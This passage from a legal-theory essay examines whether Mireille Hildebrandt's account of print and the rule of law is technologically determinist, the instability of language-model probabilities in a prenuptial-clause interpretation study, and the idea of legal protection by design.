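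Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein replied in January 2026 with *Generative Misinterpretation*, which repeated some of these case studies. One concerned the Famiglios, a Florida couple whose prenuptial agreement counted the years of marriage up to the filing of a divorce petition. The wife had filed, withdrawn the petition and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which date counted. Arbel and Hoffman had given the clause to an OpenAI model, davinci-003, and asked whether the first or the second filing was decisive. They then looked at the probabilities the model assigned to the next word of its answer, which were 94.72 per cent for "second" and 0.68 per cent for "first".

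OpenAI had since withdrawn that model, so Grimmelman and colleagues put the same question to its recommended successor, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, under otherwise identical conditions. This time "first" led with 54.16 per cent, more than twice the figure for "second". The result also changed with the wording of the answer. "First" was twice as likely as "second" when the sentence began "the … filing", but "second" was five times as likely as "first" when it began "the date of the … filing". When the researchers made the question multiple-choice, the model almost always picked option A, whichever date that option stood for.

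The experiment is strong evidence against trusting a single probability from a single model, but weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Its tests used systems from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 generations, and the GPT-4 models already seemed less sensitive to the order of the options. Better models would not remove the article's other objection, that a stable answer might still measure the wrong thing. The likelihood of a word in a sentence is not obviously the likelihood that the Famiglios, or English speakers generally, understood the clause that way. *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) also warns lawyers against relying on chatbots to settle questions of meaning, but accepts language models as one tool among others.

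If an official used a language model to draft a refusal letter to the benefits claimant, the claimant would receive reasons in ordinary language instead of just a score, and could dispute them before a tribunal. But those reasons would justify the refusal only if the official had considered them and was prepared to answer for them. An official who signs two hundred such letters a day without reading them has not interpreted the statute, even if the letters are well reasoned.

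## Is the argument technologically determinist?

Hildebrandt's thesis is open to the charge of technological determinism, the view that technology causes social and institutional change or is its main driver. The charge can mean that she thinks print caused the rule of law, that she treats technology as the main driver of legal change and institutions as secondary, or that she thinks the rule of law cannot outlast the medium that made it possible. Someone could hold any one of these views without the others, and the charge fits her texts better in some of these senses than in others.

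Hildebrandt has denied being a technological determinist, and none of the commentators cited here calls her one. In *How the Law Learns in the Digital Society* (2021), the legal sociologist Christoph Graber defines determinism as the view that technology develops by its own internal logic, free of social influence, and notes that it is hard to find an author who openly supports it. He cites Hildebrandt's 2015 book only for the phrase "pre-emptive computing". He is more critical of Thomas Vesting and Karl-Heinz Ladeur, two German legal theorists who also hold that speech, writing, print and computer networks have shaped the law. He writes that their history of law through its media risks becoming "overly deferential to technological change", but he does not call them determinists. Matthew Jewell's admiring 2016 review of Hildebrandt's book does not raise the matter. Ződi and Bódig come closest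 to the charge but never use the word.

### The denials and the 2016–2017 symposium

Two of the denials are in footnotes to the 2016 lecture. In one, Hildebrandt says that affording something means "making it possible", not causing or determining it. In the other, she says that the force of law depends on what the prevailing infrastructure affords. She adds that this does not imply determinism, "though it steers free of naive voluntarisms", meaning the belief that people can make whatever they like of a technology. McBride places affordance between the same two extremes, the view that objects are neutral and people alone decide what to do with them, and the view that technologies "drive and dictate societal change".

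The journal *Critical Analysis of Law* published a symposium on the 2015 book, with reviews by Roger Brownsword, Ryan Calo, Julie Cohen, Ian Kerr and Charles Raab. In her reply, *Law As an Affordance*, Hildebrandt says she revisits the dependencies between law and its "technological embodiment" without "falling prey to economic, political, social or even technological determinism". She thus refuses to explain law by any single factor, whether technology, economics or another. The 2023 study by COHUBICOL adds that print did not "logically imply" the rule of law, meaning that independent courts, for example, could not have been deduced from printed text. This is a different claim from saying that print did not cause the rule of law.

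Kerr (2019), one of two reviewers who directly took up law's dependence on technology, summarises his review, *The Devil Is in the Defaults*, as a study of defaults, the settings that hold until somebody changes them. He treats human memory as a natural default that writing shifted, "reconfiguring our brains, culture and politics in the process". That claim is as strong as any in Hildebrandt, but Kerr is less interested in technology's power than in who controls it. He argues that courts and legislators regulate legal defaults with the public good in view, while private companies alone decide how to set technological ones. His remedy is a statute that requires "privacy by default". He closes by asking whether smart technologies could ever legitimately displace the rule of law, and strongly hints that they could not, which moves the argument from what technology will do to what people ought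 to accept.

In *Affording Fundamental Rights*, Cohen (2017) argues that digital technologies continually shape and pre-empt people's beliefs and choices, and that legal discourse about rights is incomplete because it leaves this out. It therefore needs "extension into the register of affordances". On this view, a right to receive information would concern what a search engine lets a reader find as well as what the state forbids. Cohen accepts a good deal of dependence on technology, yet she concludes that the law should make demands on how people design it. Such demands would have little point if design followed its own course.

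### Whether print caused the rule of law

Hildebrandt says her argument is not technologically determinist, and her account of the steps from writing to the rule of law supports this. COHUBICOL's slides *Law and CS in a Constitutional Democracy* (2022) list the steps. The early ones concern the effects of writing. Next come lawyers, who act as a buffer between ruler and ruled, then the bureaucratic state that absorbs them, and finally the internal division of sovereignty. About half of the list consists of professions and offices, which printing alone could not have created.

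Her project's wording is less careful than its position. In the same paragraph that denies causation, COHUBICOL says that the need for interpretation "triggered" both the need for closure and the "inevitable" ability to contest. McBride, adapting a formula from the design theorists Maier and Fadel, writes the general idea as a chain:

Δ environment ⇒ Δ affordance ⇒ Δ behaviour

Here Δ stands for a change. Read on its own, the chain is technologically determinist, but McBride largely withdraws this claim in the surrounding sentences. The second arrow marks only a possibility, since a change in affordances "may" change behaviour, and influence also runs the other way.

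Hildebrandt's causal language fits one part of her argument, the need for interpretation. When thousands of strangers have to apply the same written rule, interpretation is almost inevitable, but an independent court is not. She can therefore be nearly determinist about the need for interpretation without being determinist about the rule of law, and saying so would prevent much misunderstanding.

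### Whether technology is the main driver

The critics have a better case on this point. Ződi and Bódig write that Hildebrandt and Brownsword, a British legal theorist of technology, touch on social and institutional trends "only sporadically". They say this gives the impression, "perhaps unwittingly", that technological progress transforms law by itself, when it is the interaction of technology with its social surroundings that does so. They propose three other places to look for an explanation.

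An administrative state takes responsibility for regulating broad areas of life and builds a bureaucracy to do so. Ződi and Bódig describe several pressures that push such a state towards technology. Voters and interest groups keep demanding regulation, but governments find it difficult to spend money on their own staff, so they struggle to turn down software that might save labour. In technical fields such as energy supply, officials often lack the expertise they need. Keeping a human regulator is also hard to justify where a machine protects life or property better.

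This account of the longer history of control techniques draws on James Beniger's work on the origins of the information society. The industrial revolution set off flows of goods and energy that existing methods could not control. Organisations responded with bureaucracy, regulated processes and standards, and later with the telegraph, the tabulator and the computer. Government offices developed bureaucratic administration, large companies perfected it in the mid-nineteenth century, and the state then adopted the improved version.

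On internet platforms, code is the ordinary means of control and private companies write most of the rules. Public regulation increasingly consists of regulating these private regulators. Ződi and Bódig accept that technology drives some of this change, since platforms force regulators to adjust. Their disagreement with Hildebrandt is therefore partly about how much technology drives legal change.

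Ződi and Bódig's sharper criticism is that Hildebrandt overlooks the people who design devices. She counts a device's effects on behaviour as normative even if nobody intended them, and they reply that this looks plausible only if one ignores the designers. They use Brownsword's example of a golf club that used to penalise members for driving carts off the path, then buys carts whose GPS keeps them on it. Brownsword thinks an impossibility has replaced the norm, because members can no longer leave the path. Ződi and Bódig answer that norms still apply, but now guide the people responsible for the cart's settings. An account that leaves those people out makes the cart seem to govern the golfers, so it can sound determinist even if the writer does not believe in determinism.

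The three drivers apply poorly to print, since platforms have no close counterpart in the age of the press and the modern administrative state came centuries after Gutenberg. The method is still useful, because one can ask of any medium who wanted to use it and for what. Rulers wanted their commands to reach farther, English lawyers worried about outsiders reading their books, and Chinese publishers wanted to sell the imperial code. Hildebrandt mentions rulers and lawyers, but she says much more about what reading text requires than about why a government would tolerate a court that rules against it. She also gives print a very important role when she says in the lecture that the "deep structure of modern law" rests on the affordances of the press.

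In Hildebrandt's defence, a scholar may study one factor closely without claiming that it outweighs the others. Her own material also contains a good counterexample to the view that institutions are secondary to technology. In a footnote to the lecture, she reports two rulings by the Dutch Court of Appeal of Arnhem-Leeuwarden. In February 2014 the court held that a decision made by software without human intervention did not count as a decision by the civil servant in charge. In June, in a similar case, it attributed such a decision to the civil servant because he was responsible for the system. The judges had changed their minds because of information from the public prosecutor's office. The two automated decisions were alike, but their legal standing depended on how the court interpreted them.

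The charge of technological determinism therefore holds in a mild form. Hildebrandt does not claim that institutions matter less than technology, but she describes them so briefly that readers may think she does.

### Whether the rule of law can outlast print

Hildebrandt usually puts this point as a warning. In the lecture she fears that data-driven systems may devour the "procedural kernel" of the rule of law, meaning people's ability to stand up for their rights against powerful opponents. But she calls this a possibility to face, and adds that without close collaboration between lawyers and computer scientists, the protection of the rule of law can be neither "sustained nor reinvented". She would not ask for computer scientists' help if she believed that the rule of law had to die with the press.

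Some of the project's language sounds more determinist, as when COHUBICOL describes the affordances of text as "the very means" by which legal rights and powers protect people. If this is meant literally, people would lose that protection if law stopped relying on text, and the project is predicting that loss rather than warning that it could happen.

Hildebrandt gives too little attention to the reverse case, in which the rule of law can weaken while the medium stays the same. In 2018 Poland lowered the retirement age of sitting Supreme Court judges by an ordinary written statute, and the European Union's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that this violated judicial independence. The example is consistent with her argument, since she holds that the rule of law needs institutions as well as text. But it suggests that a government that wants to avoid control by its courts has quicker ways to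 do so than changing the medium of law.

### Whether "affords" can be tested

The word "affords" lets Hildebrandt avoid determinism, but it also makes her claim compatible with every possible history, and therefore uninformative to a historian. The claim that print made the rule of law possible is consistent with Qing China, where printing did not produce it. It would be equally consistent with independent courts that came before print, since some other medium could have afforded them.

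Graber (2018) makes a related complaint in *Artificial Intelligence, Affordances and Fundamental Rights*. He recounts that some reviewers of the 2015 book said it lacked a full theory of affordance, and that Hildebrandt responded by speaking of the affordances of law itself as well as of technologies. He thinks the concept "lost its edge" as a result. If discourses and social systems have affordances just as objects do, the word no longer helps describe how material things and social life affect each other.

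Graber would restrict the term "affordance" to technologies and ask how technologies come to have affordances. Following the anthropologist Bryan Pfaffenberger, he answers that designers and the people affected by a design work them out together. The hashtag, for example, came from users. In August 2007 Chris Messina, a Twitter user, suggested marking topics with the # sign so that people could group their posts, which the service did not then let them do. If print is similar, nobody can infer from the press alone what it affords the law, because printers, lawyers and litigants helped determine that. This complicates the claim, but it also gives researchers specific groups to study.

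Hildebrandt draws a distinction that could make her thesis testable. She says that thinking in terms of affordances directs attention to the conditions under which a technology "may overdetermine its effect", as distinct from conditions that merely favour the effect. To test the thesis this way, she would have to say in advance which conditions belong to each kind.

A comparative claim would be easier to check, for instance that people can contest a decision more readily when officials apply a rule by reading it than when a program applies it. A researcher could compare two benefits offices under the same statute and tribunal, one where officials read claimants' letters and one that uses a program. The study could measure how many refused claimants appeal, how often they win on a ground nobody had raised before, and how long they go without money. If claimants did as well at the office with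 the program, that would count against Hildebrandt. If they did worse only where the government had also restricted appeals, the restriction would explain the difference. For print, the nearest equivalent is the comparison of otherwise similar legal systems that Ross recommended. The thesis therefore has testable content, but Hildebrandt has proposed neither kind of test, and its empirical part remains largely unexamined.

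### Legal protection by design

Hildebrandt proposes building ways to challenge a system into the system itself, which assumes that people can choose how it is designed. In her 2015 book, she writes that mechanisms that steer people's behaviour must be "visible and contestable". Her lecture illustrates this with A/B testing. A company shows half of its visitors one version of a web page and half another, keeps whichever sells more, and repeats this continuously. The visitors don't know about the comparison, so they cannot object to it. She imagines a state running similar tests on convicted offenders to find the sentence that best improves their later conduct.

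Visibility alone would not help an offender who could not act on it. Hildebrandt therefore insists that machine learning should not determine the lives of those subject to the law without "effective legal remedies". She also wants developers of legal prediction tools to serve those who must obey the law before those who administer it. She objects to a market in which only the clients of wealthy law firms can use the results. The "computational counterclaims" she later called for serve the same purpose.

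COHUBICOL distinguishes legal protection by design from two programmes with similar names. "Legal by design" means automating compliance, as when a tax program refuses to submit a return that it classes as unlawful. "Ethics by design" means building in values, which may be only the designer's own. Under legal protection by design, a democratic legislature would require the tax program to show which rule it had applied and to pass the taxpayer's objection to somebody able to overrule it. The closest law in force is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires organisations to build data protection into their systems and gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions. Hildebrandt's book developed the idea partly through the draft of that regulation.

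The proposal to build contestability into code creates a dilemma for the thesis about text. If engineers can do this, contestability does not need text, and the long argument about script and print matters less for the future than it seemed to. If they cannot, text is necessary, and Hildebrandt is claiming much more than that text "affords" protection.

Her work supports a reply to the charge of determinism. COHUBICOL suggests that the infrastructure of text itself offered "a kind of legal protection by design", although the inventors of the press had no such aim. Legislators and judges still had to build on it deliberately, by writing norms and setting up procedures that people could invoke, and institutions had to back that protection. But ordinary language is already ambiguous, whereas programmers have to make room for ambiguity on purpose. On this reply, contestability does not strictly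 need text, but it takes more work without it.

Yet the other half of the dilemma partly remains. Software can record an objection, suspend a penalty and forward the file. At some point, though, a person has to argue that the rule means something else, and someone with authority has to answer with reasons. All of Hildebrandt's remedies seem to lead to this exchange. Natural language and an institution where objections are heard therefore look necessary to her idea of protection, which is a stronger claim than saying that they "afford" it. But the claim is about language and courts, so an oral hearing would satisfy it as well as a printed brief.

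Kerr's point about defaults applies to such designs, since companies and government departments have little reason to install a way for others to overrule them. A legislature would have to require it and a court would have to enforce the requirement, so legal protection by design depends on the rule of law that it is supposed to preserve. It can work only if legislatures and courts act while those who run the systems still obey them.
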